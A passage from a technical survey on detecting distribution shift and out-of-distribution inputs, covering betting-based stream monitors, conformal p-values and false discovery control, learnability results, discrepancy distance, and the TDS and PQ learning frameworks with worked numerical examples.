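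The delays are averages over streams that continue after the change for 150 observations in the clinical notes and 300 in the other data. A stream with no alarm is counted as detected at its end, which understates the delay of slow monitors. The change always came after 50 or 100 observations, so the experiments don't show how the monitors behave after a long period without a change.

**False alarms.** Reusing the reference sample weakens the guarantee. Zhou and colleagues prove that the average run length is at least 1/α in the limit as m grows, if the functions f_t are bounded, not too complex and chosen without using the reference sample. In simulations with m between 10 and 1,000, the average run length was above the target in every case except m = 10 with a target of 10,000. On unchanged streams of reviews and bird photographs, the monitors that didn't use a language model also met their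 targets, within sampling error. The language-model monitor wasn't tested this way because of the cost. Its false-alarm control rests on the argument that the language model affects only the choice of features.

The simulations drew a new reference sample for each stream, whereas a deployed monitor has only one. Suppose f is fixed, with values between 0 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.22. With m = 30, the reference average has a standard error of 0.04. If this average is too low by that amount, every bet has a positive expected payoff even though P = Q. At λ = 0.5, log wealth then grows by about 0.014 per observation, and a single bettor reaches 10,000 after about 650 observations. If the average is too high by the same amount, false alarms are very rare. The run length averaged over many reference samples can therefore be satisfactory even when some of the samples lead to early alarms.

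In this example, an error of one standard error makes wealth grow unless m is at least about 320. A function that the monitor keeps relearning may be less vulnerable, because its errors aren't always in the same direction.

### Conformal martingales and expected shifts

Conformal test martingales avoid this problem by using ranks. The operator fixes a score in advance, such as a photograph's distance from the centre of the reference sample. To calculate a new photograph's p-value, the operator ranks its score from the top among all scores so far, including the reference scores, breaks ties at random, and divides the rank by the number of scores. If the whole sequence is exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, however small the reference sample is. The bettor can therefore use any payoff that averages zero over that range, such as 1 − 2p, which is positive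 when the new score ranks in the top half, and Ville's inequality applies exactly.

Later shifted photographs provide less evidence because they are also compared with earlier shifted ones. Suppose every shifted photograph scores higher than all n photographs from before the change. After j shifted photographs, the average payoff is about n/(n + j), so it halves by the time j equals n. A short reference history therefore still limits detection, though it doesn't cause false alarms. The usual version also needs a fixed score, and a poorly chosen one may miss the change. Zhou and colleagues used this version for the fixed monitors in their experiments.

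The operator may not want an alarm for a shift they expect. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) generalises the method by weighting each past observation when computing the p-value. Suppose the operator expects cats to rise from 10% to 30% of the photographs, with the other classes shrinking in proportion. Each earlier cat then gets a weight of 3 and every other earlier photograph a weight of 7/9, before the weights are scaled to add up to 1. The monitor then tests whether the stream follows the expected shift, and the bettor can profit from other changes that affect the score.

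The guarantee now depends on the weights. Exact weights for a general null hypothesis require the joint distribution of the data and a sum over all possible orderings, so Prinster and colleagues look for simpler forms that are practical to compute. If the operator estimates the weights from data, estimation errors can cause false alarms even when the shift is exactly the expected one.

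## Flagging small batches and single inputs

A monitor on a data stream can wait until it has seen enough photographs, but sometimes the operator has to decide immediately what to do with four new photographs, or just one.

Shifts quickly become harder to detect as the batch shrinks. Suppose cats rise from 10% to 30% of the photographs, and an operator who knows both proportions uses the best possible test at the 5% level, which counts the cats in the batch. This test detects the rise 98% of the time with 50 photographs and about 77% of the time with 20. With one photograph, the best test raises an alarm for a randomly chosen half of all cats, and detects the rise 15% of the time.

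With a single input, the operator usually wants to know instead whether that photograph came from P. Suppose one ordinary photograph in 100 is completely white from overexposure, while a broken shutter produces only white photographs. No detector can distinguish a white photograph from P from an OOD one, because the two are identical. Three white photographs in a row would be strong evidence of a broken shutter, because a working camera would produce them with a probability of about one in a million. For one white photograph, the probability that it came from a broken shutter depends on what percentage of all photographs do. If it is 1%, broken shutters produce about half of the white photographs, but the reference data contain no information about that percentage.

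### Learning only from the reference sample

Tests that learn a kernel or a classifier usually train on part of the query sample. With a batch of four photographs, this leaves two for training and two for testing. *LOTTERY* (Tian, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that learns only from the reference photographs, for use when the reference sample is large and the query batch is tiny.

1. Split the reference sample into a training part, a calibration part and a held-out part.
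2. Use the training part to build several scores, each of which turns a photograph into one number.
3. Standardise each score by subtracting its mean on the calibration part and dividing by its standard deviation there.
4. Average each standardised score over the query batch, square the average, and add up the squares with weights.
5. Run a permutation test with this statistic on the query batch and the held-out part.

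One score is the Mahalanobis distance, the squared distance from the reference mean, adjusted for the features' variances and correlations. Another is the average distance to the nearest training photographs. The local outlier factor compares the density of training photographs around a point with the density around its neighbours. The remaining scores are kernel similarities to chosen reference photographs.

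The weight of a score is its sensitivity divided by its instability. Sensitivity is how far the average score moves when the calibration photographs are slightly perturbed, and instability is the variance of the average over random calibration batches. If the weight ignored sensitivity, a nearly constant score could get a huge weight without helping to detect a shift. Instability should hardly matter under the published formulas, because every standardised score has a variance of 1 on the calibration photographs, so the variance of the batch average is the same for every score, apart from simulation error. In a test with 50 query points from clusters in the plane, weighting raised the power from 66% to 82%, probably mostly because of sensitivity.

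The scores and weights don't depend on the query batch or the held-out part, so the permutation test keeps its false-alarm guarantee for every P and every batch size.

The main image experiment used CIFAR-10 photographs and adversarially perturbed copies. In these copies, an attacker changes each pixel value by at most 4/255 of its range to mislead a network. All tests used the network's internal features, with 100 reference images and α = 0.05. With two query images, LOTTERY had 81% power, and the next best test had 15%. The table gives the power for larger batches.

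| Test | 4 images | 8 images | 14 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOTTERY | 97% | 99.8% | 100% |
| MMD, median width | 52% | 87% | 99% |
| MMD-FUSE | 30% | 72% | 98% |
| Deep kernel | 21% | 53% | 66% |

These perturbations are in one respect easy to detect, because the attack targets the same network that supplies the features, so a change barely visible in the pixels may move the features a long way. On a second network, LOTTERY's power was 51% with two images and 69% with four. (One competitor's reported power there is 100% with two images, which is hard to believe because no competitor exceeded 16% with four.) No test could do as well against the rise in cats, where the best possible power with two photographs is 18%.

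Extra reference data help only if the test has enough to learn from. On the clusters, with 50 query points and 100 reference points, LOTTERY's power was 8%, below MMD-FUSE's 12%. Its power rose to 41% with 400 reference points and 73% with 1,000, while the median-width MMD test stayed at about 6%.

Anomaly scores can discard information that would reveal a shift. In another experiment, the reference distribution was a standard Gaussian in ten dimensions, and the query distribution was the same except that one coordinate was shifted by one standard deviation. With 4,000 reference points and 50 query points, LOTTERY had a power of 44%, although an ordinary MMD test needs only about 50 points per sample for 95% power against this shift. The average Mahalanobis distance rises only from 10 to 11, while individual distances have a standard deviation of about 4.5. This distance measures how far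 a point lies from the centre but not in which direction, so it misses most of the difference. Combining several scores still helped, since the best single score had a power of 32%.

Tian and colleagues also prove that the test is consistent if at least one score has a different average under P and Q. In the proof, a shuffled batch contains only a fraction of the query points, so its average score shifts by only that fraction of the difference. But the averages converge only as the query batch, the calibration part and the held-out part all grow, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the test will detect a shift from a batch of four.

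### The conformal p-value

If the query batch is a single photograph, the permutation test reduces to ranking that photograph's statistic among those of the held-out photographs, which gives a conformal p-value.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, set out the method for any anomaly score. The user trains a score s on one part of the reference sample, with larger values meaning more unusual, and computes it on N further reference photographs, the calibration set. For a new photograph x,

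p(x) = (1 + the number of calibration scores at least as large as s(x))/(N + 1).

With N = 999, a photograph whose score is higher than all but nine of the calibration scores has p = 10/1000 = 0.01.

If x came from P, independently of the reference data, then x and the N calibration photographs are exchangeable. Since s is a fixed rule, the ranking argument for permutation tests applies to their scores. Without ties, the score of x is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to N + 1, so its p-value is at most α with probability at most α. Ties can only raise the p-value.

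This argument holds for any P and however poor the score is, so even a useless detector can have valid p-values. The p-value is also not the probability that a photograph is normal. In the shutter example, a score that ranks white photographs highest gives each of them a p-value of about 0.01, whether broken shutters produced half of them or nearly all.

### One calibration set

Conformal p-values limit false alarms only on average over calibration sets, so they have the same weakness as a stream monitor with one small reference sample. If the operator's only calibration set contains unusually few high scores, the detector raises too many false alarms every day.

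The size of this effect doesn't depend on P either. Without ties, the true false-alarm rate follows a Beta(ℓ, N + 1 − ℓ) distribution across calibration sets, where ℓ is α(N + 1) rounded down. At α = 0.05 with 99 calibration photographs, about one operator in ten has a true rate above 8%. With 999 photographs, that cutoff drops to just under 6%. The relative spread is about 1/√(Nα), so very small thresholds require large calibration sets.

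Bates and colleagues construct larger p-values that satisfy a stronger condition. With probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets, the false-alarm rate is at most t for every threshold t at once. The chance that a normal photograph scores above the i-th highest calibration score is distributed like the i-th smallest of N uniform random numbers. Bates and colleagues find upper limits b₁ to b_N such that, with probability 1 − δ, all N ordered numbers are at or below their limits. They then replace the p-value i/(N + 1) with b_i.

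For N = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, one version of this adjustment raises a p-value from 0.025 to 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. A standard constant-width error band would raise the smallest p-value to about 0.04, making the most unusual inputs much harder to flag.

Sharing a calibration set also makes the p-values dependent. The p-values of any two normal inputs have a correlation of 1/(N + 2), which is small, but the effect accumulates over many inputs. Fisher's combination test checks a whole batch by summing −2 log p over its inputs and comparing the sum with its distribution for independent p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that, with three times as many query inputs as calibration points, a nominal 5% test has a false-alarm rate of about 20.5% in large samples. For one calibration set in ten, the rate is above 71.7%. They give a correction for the average rate.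 LOTTERY doesn't need this correction because it shuffles whole batches.

### Controlling the share of false discoveries

Most of the flagged inputs can be false alarms even when each input's p-value is valid. Suppose 100 of 10,000 photographs are out-of-distribution, and an operator flags every photograph with a p-value of at most 0.05. Even if this catches all 100, it also flags about 495 normal photographs, so about 83% of the flags are false.

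The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of flagged inputs that are normal, counting the share as zero when nothing is flagged. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps the FDR at or below α as follows.

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m.
3. Flag the k inputs with the smallest p-values, or none if there is no such k.

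We expect at most mt normal inputs to have p-values at or below a threshold t. If k inputs are flagged, mt/k is therefore a conservative estimate of the fraction of them that are normal, and the rule keeps this estimate at or below α.

The usual proof of FDR control assumes independent p-values, but it also works under a kind of positive dependence. Bates and colleagues prove that conformal p-values are dependent in this way, because unusually high calibration scores raise the p-values of all inputs together. The FDR is then at most α times the proportion of normal inputs. This bound holds for every P and any OOD inputs, as long as the normal inputs are independent of each other and of the reference data. Like the original guarantee, it holds on average over calibration sets.

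FDR is an average, and the share of false flags can vary a lot from one list to the next. If no input is OOD, every flag is false, and an FDR limit of 10% means that the procedure flags something in at most one screening in ten. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) instead bounds the share of false flags in a given list. It uses the fact that, when there are no ties, the joint distribution of the normal inputs' p-values depends only on the number of normal inputs and the size of the calibration set.

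A small calibration set can prevent the procedure from flagging anything. *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2026) notes that with N calibration examples, conformal p-values take only the values 1/(N + 1), 2/(N + 1) and so on up to 1. With 999 calibration photographs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. An operator who screens 10,000 photographs at an FDR of 10% compares the k-th smallest p-value with k/100,000, which doesn't reach 0.001 until k = 100.

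The procedure therefore flags at least 100 photographs or none. To flag any, it needs 100 photographs with a p-value of 0.001, or 200 with p-values up to 0.002, or 300 with p-values up to 0.003, and so on. Suppose 60 strange photographs score above the whole calibration set. On average, about ten normal ones will too, and the procedure will usually flag none of the 70. With the adjusted p-values, whose guarantee applies to a single calibration set, the minimum rises from 100 flags to about 460.

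To flag a single photograph among 10,000, the operator needs 99,999 calibration photographs. With 9,999, the operator must flag at least ten photographs or none. Screening the photographs in groups of 100 also makes a single flag possible, because one p-value of 0.001 is enough in a group of that size. But the 10% limit then applies to each group separately. In groups with no OOD photographs every flag is false, so the false share of all flags across the groups can exceed 10%.

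### Scores in current use

Conformal calibration chooses a threshold for an existing score. Apart from creating ties, it leaves the ranking unchanged, so it cannot make a poor score better at separating normal inputs from OOD ones. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026), which trains an image classifier to detect OOD inputs, uses 1 − p as its OOD score and can set the threshold so that it flags 5% of normal inputs. A common benchmark uses the same rate, measuring the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of normal ones.

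Combining calibrated detectors can raise the false-alarm rate above the level set for each one. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) calibrates three scores to a false-alarm rate of 5% each: a nearest-neighbour distance, the local outlier factor, and an isolation forest score, which measures how few random splits of the data separate a point from the rest. Its strictest filter accepts an input only if all three scores are below their thresholds. The paper points out that the false-alarm guarantee holds for each threshold separately, but not for all three jointly. The filter could therefore reject up to 15% of normal inputs. Merging the scores into one number before calibrating, as LOTTERY does, would restore the 5% limit.

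For neural networks, a widely used score is the energy, computed from the logits, the network's raw outputs for each class. A simpler score is the largest class probability, but this depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all of them leaves it unchanged. The energy also reflects their overall size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that energy separates normal and OOD inputs better in some settings, but still needs calibration on representative data. It calls the conformal guarantee "distribution-free but not distribution-shift-free". If the operator calibrates on summer photographs, far more than 5% of darker winter ones may set off false alarms, even if the classifier handles them well.

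### Whether a detector can learn to recognise every OOD input

None of these guarantees says how many OOD inputs a detector will catch. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask when training on normal data alone can ensure good detection. Leaving aside the classes of the normal inputs, let E_in be the probability that a detector flags a normal input, E_out the probability that it accepts an OOD one, and π the share of OOD inputs. The total error is

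(1 − π)E_in + πE_out.

Here, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection counts as learnable if some algorithm, trained on n inputs, has an expected error within ε(n) of the lowest error that detectors in its class can achieve, where ε(n) tends to zero as n grows. The same ε(n) must work for every pair of normal and OOD distributions under consideration.

They prove that this requires a "linear condition". For every pair and every π, the smallest possible total error must equal

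(1 − π) × (smallest possible E_in) + π × (smallest possible E_out).

A single detector must come arbitrarily close to minimising both errors at once. This condition is necessary because the training data contain no information about π, so the algorithm can't choose a detector to suit it.

The condition fails for the white photographs. Accepting everything makes E_in zero, and flagging everything makes E_out zero, so the right-hand side is zero. But a detector that flags white photographs has a total error of at least 0.01(1 − π), and one that accepts them has an error of at least π, so flagging is better only if π is above about 1%.

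Overlaps like this are always possible when all pairs are allowed, so Fang and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can learn OOD detection in general, except with a trivial class of detectors. They prove a similar result for the AUC, which measures how well a detector ranks inputs, so the problem goes beyond choosing a threshold.

Even if normal and OOD inputs never overlap, OOD detection isn't learnable for many classes of detectors with finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the detectors in a class can divide into normal and OOD in every possible way. In ordinary supervised learning, a finite VC dimension guarantees that a class is learnable. Common neural networks of fixed size have finite VC dimension, but even without overlap, they can learn OOD detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

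Digital photographs meet that requirement, but meeting it hardly helps in practice. If there are finitely many possible inputs and the training and shifted distributions never overlap, a detector can memorise the training inputs and flag everything else. There are about 10^7398 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so this detector would flag practically every new photograph.

The more useful positive result is that, when there are finitely many possible distributions of normal data, detection is learnable if and only if each has a detector that nearly minimises both errors against every OOD distribution that might accompany it. Fang and colleagues advise designing different detectors for different situations, because no single detector will work in all of them.

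### One sample size for every distribution

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that these results are too pessimistic to explain why detectors do reasonably well in practice. The two papers differ on whether one sample size must be enough for every pair of distributions. Fang and colleagues require this, which Garov and Chaudhuri call uniform learnability. Under non-uniform learnability, the algorithm determines when to stop drawing training data. It must stop eventually, and when it does, its total error must be within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ, but the number of inputs it needs may be arbitrarily large for some distributions.

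Garov and Chaudhuri also assume that the algorithm knows π. They prove that the assumption makes no difference when some detector can reach zero error. It matters when the distributions overlap, since an operator who knew that broken shutters produced 5% of all photographs would flag the white ones.

| Assumption about normal and OOD inputs | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
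| They do not overlap | No | No |
| They are more than a known distance τ apart | Yes | If the normal inputs lie in a region of known size |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities has a known smoothness | Yes | If the normal inputs lie in a region of known size |
| No overlap, and the normal inputs fill a convex region | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| The same, and the normal inputs have a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

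The second row has the simplest algorithm. It accepts every input within τ of a training input, so it never accepts an OOD one. As training data accumulate, the accepted region covers more of the normal inputs, and testing the algorithm on fresh normal inputs shows when it flags few enough of them. It needs far more data if the normal inputs form a million separate clusters than if they form ten, and no fixed sample size is enough however many clusters there are. If the inputs lie in a region of diameter R in d dimensions, the number of clusters is at most of order (R/τ)^d. With R = 10τ and 3,072 dimensions, this is 10^3072, so the uniform guarantee is of no practical use for raw photographs.

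A smooth OOD density has much the same effect as a gap between normal and OOD inputs. If the density of OOD inputs is zero at every normal input and can't rise quickly, few OOD inputs lie close to a normal one. The algorithm can then accept a small ball around each training input with little risk of accepting OOD inputs.

For a convex region, the method accepts everything in the convex hull of the training inputs, the smallest convex set that contains them. This fails if nearly all the normal inputs lie on a circle and only a few inside it. The hull of any finite sample is then a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners, so the method rejects normal inputs anywhere else on the circle. This can't happen if the inputs have a density, because the boundary of the region then has probability zero.

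In the first row, the relaxed definition doesn't help. Suppose two archives contain different photographs from the same camera, and only those in the first count as normal. A detector trained on part of the first archive cannot tell the rest of that archive from the second. A detector that accepts only photographs it has seen never accepts one from the second archive, but if the normal distribution is continuous, no photograph repeats and it flags every new normal photograph too. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no learning rule has an expected error below π(1 − π) for every pair of distributions without overlap. With 10% OOD inputs this is 9%, hardly better than the 10% from accepting everything. Their proof uses a class of detectors with a VC dimension of 1, so it disproves a conjecture by Fang and co-authors that a finite VC dimension is sufficient whenever the class contains an error-free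 detector.

A positive answer in the table still depends on an assumption about OOD inputs, such as the gap τ, and we can't confirm that assumption from normal data. Conformal calibration shows how large a gap a given detector needs. Suppose the score is the distance to the nearest training photograph, and calibration at 5% sets the threshold at r. The detector then flags every input farther than r from all the training photographs, so it catches every OOD input if the gap is larger than r.

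In high dimension, r can be very large. For a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions with 1,000 training points, r is about 43, while two random points are typically about 45 apart. This is one reason to compute distances on a network's features. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that suitable training can produce such a separation there. The calibration photographs determine r there too, but they can't show whether future OOD inputs will lie beyond it.

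## Alarms tied to prediction error

A two-sample test can raise an alarm over a harmless shift and miss a harmful one. Suppose the image classifier is 95% accurate on every class, with its mistakes spread evenly over the other classes, and cats rise from 10% to 11% of the photographs. Its overall accuracy stays at 95%, but with 30,000 photographs per sample, a test comparing the proportions of predicted cats rejects P = Q more than 95% of the time.

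A small shift can also cause many errors. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond Perturbations* that an adversary who finds one input that a classifier gets wrong can repeat it. Suppose a classifier is 99% accurate, and a spammer sends near-copies of one misclassified photograph until they make up 3% of the batch. The error rate rises from 1% to almost 4%. The total variation distance is about 0.03, and for a kernel with values between 0 and 1 the MMD is at most 0.042. The distribution-free MMD test, whose threshold is 0.154 for 1,000 photographs per sample, will almost always miss the shift.

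### Discrepancy distance

If the labelling rule f* stays the same, a classifier h is wrong exactly where h and f* disagree, so its error changes only if the probability of that disagreement changes. Since f* is unknown, discrepancy distance takes the worst case over a class C of classifiers:

disc(P, Q) = sup over f₁, f₂ in C of |P(f₁(x) ≠ f₂(x)) − Q(f₁(x) ≠ f₂(x))|.

If C contains both h and f*, the error of h under Q differs from its error under P by at most disc(P, Q).

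Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability over all events, while discrepancy is the largest difference over only the sets on which two classifiers in C disagree. Discrepancy is therefore never larger, and it can be far smaller. Suppose each input is a brightness between 0 and 1, and each classifier in C labels inputs "day" above some threshold and "night" below it. Two such classifiers disagree on the interval between their thresholds. The ripples 1 + sin(2πjx) change the probability of an interval by at most 1/(πj), so for j = 100 the discrepancy is only about 0.003, while the total variation distance is still 0.318. If the true rule is also a threshold, these ripples can't change the error of any classifier in C by more than about 0.3 percentage points.

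This advantage shrinks as the class becomes more flexible. If C contains networks that can fit almost any labelling, two of them can disagree on almost any set, and the discrepancy comes close to the total variation distance.

When no classifier in C is always right, the bound needs another term. Let λ be the smallest sum of errors under P and Q that a single classifier in C can achieve, and let

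disc_h(P, Q) = sup over f in C of [Q(h(x) ≠ f(x)) − P(h(x) ≠ f(x))].

Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, states the standard bound:

error of h under Q ≤ error of h under P + λ + disc_h(P, Q).

To see why, let f be the classifier that achieves λ. The error of h under Q is at most Q(h ≠ f) plus the error of f under Q. Q(h ≠ f) exceeds P(h ≠ f) by at most disc_h(P, Q), and P(h ≠ f) is at most the sum of the errors of h and f under P. The errors of f under P and Q add up to λ.

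λ cannot be estimated from unlabelled data. Suppose vans are relabelled as trucks while the inputs stay the same. The discrepancy is zero, but any classifier is wrong about each van either before or after the change, so λ is at least the share of vans.

The discrepancy term, in contrast, depends only on unlabelled inputs. The sample size needed to estimate it depends on the VC dimension of C and not on P or Q, so a detection guarantee can hold for every pair of distributions, which is impossible for total variation. The discrepancy is difficult to compute because its definition involves a search over all of C. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) gives the first proof that this search is hard in general. The known algorithms take exponential time even for halfspaces, which are classifiers with a flat boundary.

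### Testable learning with distribution shift

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, avoid this search by letting the learner refuse. In TDS learning, as they call it, the learner receives labelled data from P and unlabelled data from Q. It either rejects the query batch or accepts it and outputs a classifier. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must satisfy two conditions:

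- **Soundness:** if it accepts, the classifier's error under Q is at most ε.
- **Completeness:** if Q = P, it accepts.

Soundness must hold for every Q. Completeness is a false-alarm guarantee, and it rules out the trivial learner that rejects everything. The definition doesn't require a TDS learner to accept harmless shifts, so it may reject a batch on which its classifier would have done well.

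One way to build such a learner uses the disagreement region, the set of inputs whose labels the training data leave in doubt.

1. Train a classifier f̂ on the labelled data until its error under P is at most a small number ε′.
2. Find every input on which two classifiers in C disagree, even though each differs from f̂ with probability at most ε′ under P.
3. Reject if the share of query inputs in this region exceeds a threshold between ε/2 and ε. Otherwise output f̂.

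The true rule f* is within ε′ of f̂, so f̂ can be wrong only inside the region. If Q puts at most ε of its probability there, the error of f̂ under Q is at most ε. Completeness requires ε′ to be small enough that P puts at most ε/2 of its probability in the region.

In the day-and-night example, suppose brightness is uniform under P, the true threshold is 0.5 and ε = 0.04. With 500 labelled photographs, the estimated threshold is within 0.01 of the truth almost 99% of the time. The disagreement region is the band within 0.01 of the estimate, which holds 2% of the photographs from P. The learner could reject if more than 3% of the query batch falls in this band. It then accepts a batch with brightness uniform between 0 and 0.3, even though the total variation distance from P is 0.7. If photographs taken at dusk raise the band's share to 10%, the learner rejects, though the distance may be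 only 0.08.

The guarantee fails if the class doesn't contain the true rule. A photograph of a floodlit stadium at night is bright, so f̂ labels it "day", as does every other classifier with a similar threshold. A batch of such photographs lies outside the disagreement region, so the learner accepts it even though f̂ mislabels every photograph.

### Assumptions and running times

The disagreement-region algorithm is efficient for halfspaces whose boundary passes through the centre of a Gaussian P, because the training data determine the boundary's direction precisely. It fails for halfspaces in general. Suppose the boundary lies at distance √d from the centre, where d is the number of dimensions. At most a fraction e^(−d/2) of the data lies beyond it, so the training sample will almost certainly contain only one label, and the learner cannot infer the boundary's direction from it. Every input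 at least √d from the centre, which is about half of all data from P, then belongs to the disagreement region, so the learner would reject even when Q = P.

Klivans and colleagues therefore treat such cases separately. If the training labels are all the same, the learner predicts that label everywhere, but only after checking that the query data don't extend further than a Gaussian would in any direction. Data that extend further might cross the unseen boundary. The check compares moments, which are averages of products of coordinates, up to an order of about log(1/ε).

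Moment matching also works for other classes of classifiers. The learner rejects if the moments of the query data up to some order differ from those of P. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training labels and predicts with its sign. The squared difference between two polynomials is a polynomial, so its average is nearly the same under P and Q when the moments match. The proof requires every classifier in the class to lie between two low-degree polynomials that are close together on average under P.

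The table gives some of the results. Labels are "exact" if some classifier in the class is always right under both P and Q.

| Class of classifiers | Training distribution P | Labels | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces through the centre | Log-concave, equal variance in every direction | Any | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| All halfspaces | Standard Gaussian | Exact | d^O(log(1/ε)) |
| All halfspaces | Standard Gaussian, or uniform on {−1, 1}^d | Any | About d^O(1/ε²) |
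| Decision trees with s nodes | Uniform on {−1, 1}^d | Any | d^O(log(s/ε)) |

For 3,072 pixels and ε = 0.1, the second row comes to about 10^8 steps and the third to about 10^349, ignoring the constants in the exponents. With inexact labels, the error guarantee rises from ε to ε plus a constant times λ, and Klivans and colleagues prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable.

These results assume nothing about Q, but they do assume that P has a simple known form, such as a Gaussian, which does not describe data like photographs. Even with a simple P, certifying performance under Q can take much more computation than ordinary learning. For convex regions under a Gaussian P, ordinary learning takes time exponential in roughly √d, but every TDS learner needs time exponential in d.

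### Later extensions

Chandrasekaran and colleagues make the computation easier by testing the discrepancy only between f̂ and classifiers near it. For intersections of halfspaces, among other classes, their learner must accept every Q in a broad family, including some distributions with heavy tails or several peaks. This addresses the problem of rejecting harmless shifts. Their method also separates training from testing, so a hospital could check a model on its own patients without repeating the developer's training.

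*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends TDS learning from classification to regression. Its algorithm learns networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units in polynomial time if the training distribution is bounded and satisfies a condition on its moments. The theory is still far from covering deep networks for images.

Stavropoulos addresses a weakness in the guarantee for inexact labels. The usual guarantee allows an error of λ + opt + ε, where opt is the lowest error under P of any classifier in the class. When nothing has shifted, λ is twice opt, so the guarantee allows an error of three times opt, plus ε. If the best classifier is wrong 5% of the time, a learner could be wrong 15% of the time and still satisfy the definition.

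His alternative is to require that the following quantity be small:

sup over f in C of [Q(h(x) ≠ f(x)) − error of f under P].

If a classifier f does well on the training data, h must agree with it on most of the query data. The learner can check this without query labels, and the error of h under Q is at most the rate of disagreement plus λ. The opt term disappears, which lowers the limit in the example from 15% to 10%. When P = Q, a further efficient step turns such a learner into one whose error is close to opt. Stavropoulos also uses the stronger requirement to prove a lower bound for halfspaces under a Gaussian P. Any algorithm that uses the data only through approximate averages, as gradient descent does, needs time at least d raised to a power of order 1/ε.

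### PQ learning

A TDS learner that rejects a batch gives the operator no predictions at all, even if only a tenth of the photographs are strange. In PQ learning, introduced by Goldwasser and colleagues, the learner outputs a classifier h and a set S of inputs that it is willing to classify. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every P and Q and every labelling rule f* in the class,

P(x is not in S) + Q(x is in S and h(x) ≠ f*(x)) ≤ ε.

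The first term limits how often the learner declines inputs from P. The share it declines under Q is at most the share it declines under P plus the total variation distance between P and Q. No useful limit holds for every Q, because the learner may have to decline all inputs from Q if Q is entirely new.

The algorithm, called Rejectron, works as follows.

1. Train h to fit the training labels perfectly.
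2. Search the class for a classifier c that agrees with h on every training input and disagrees with it on as many query inputs as possible.
3. Decline every input on which c and h disagree.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the remaining inputs, and stop when no such c disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the query batch.

The true rule f* also fits the training data, so it is always a candidate for c. If the inputs that h still classifies, but gets wrong, made up more than a fraction ε of the query batch, the search would find f* or a classifier that disagrees with h even more. The algorithm therefore can't stop until those errors make up at most a fraction ε of the batch. It also never declines a training input, so it rarely declines fresh inputs from P.

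A conformal p-value is computed separately for each of the spammer's near-copies, so all of them would be accepted if the original photograph looked ordinary. Rejectron uses the whole batch and can reject the cluster if another classifier that fits the training data labels it differently from the trained classifier h. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a version of the guarantee for an adversary who knows h and can replace any of the query inputs after seeing them.

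The guarantee requires a lot of data. With n labelled and n unlabelled inputs and a class of VC dimension v, Rejectron declines at most a share ε* of the inputs from P and misclassifies at most 2ε* of those from Q, where

ε* = √(8v ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

Halfspaces on raw photographs have VC dimension v = 3,073, so reaching ε* = 0.1 requires about 45 million photographs of each kind. The constants may be loose, but the rate √(v/n) is optimal up to logarithmic factors. If the best classifier in the class has error η under both distributions, no learner can guarantee a total rate of errors and refusals below order √η. With 1% label noise, this limit is of order 10%.

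Goldwasser and colleagues used handwritten letters to test a variant that needs no labels. The training data contained only lower-case letters, while the query batch also contained capitals. Most of the letters the variant declined to classify were capitals, and it was highly accurate on the letters it did classify.

### The two contracts compared

| | TDS learning | PQ learning |
|---|---|---|
| What the learner can decline | The whole batch | Single inputs |
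| Limit on errors | If it accepts, at most ε of inputs from Q | At most ε of inputs from Q are both classified and wrong |
| Limit on refusals | Accepts with high probability if Q = P | Declines at most ε of inputs from P |

PQ learning looks stronger than TDS learning, and a PQ learner easily becomes a TDS learner that rejects the batch when the PQ learner declines too many query inputs. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves the converse for learners that have to work for every P.

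If a TDS learner rejects a batch of m inputs but would have accepted a batch from P, its decision helps distinguish P from Q. Replacing the inputs one at a time turns this decision into a rule that distinguishes single inputs slightly better than chance, by a margin of order 1/m. The proof combines many such rules to divide the input space into regions. The new PQ learner declines to predict in regions where nearly all the data come from Q. It can give any answer in regions where nearly all the data come from P, because few query inputs fall there. In every other region, the TDS learner accepts and the PQ learner uses the TDS learner's classifier.

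Because of the equivalence, earlier hardness results for PQ learning also apply to TDS learning. An efficient TDS learner for halfspaces that worked for every training distribution P would solve a decades-old open problem in learning theory, so assumptions about P are probably necessary. One way to avoid them is to let the learner request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the query batch. Klivans, Patel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm of this kind for halfspaces that works for every P and Q.

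### Detectron

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) turns Rejectron's search into Detectron, a practical test for neural networks and decision trees. Detectron measures how easily another model of the same kind can agree with a deployed classifier f on the training distribution while disagreeing with it on the query batch.

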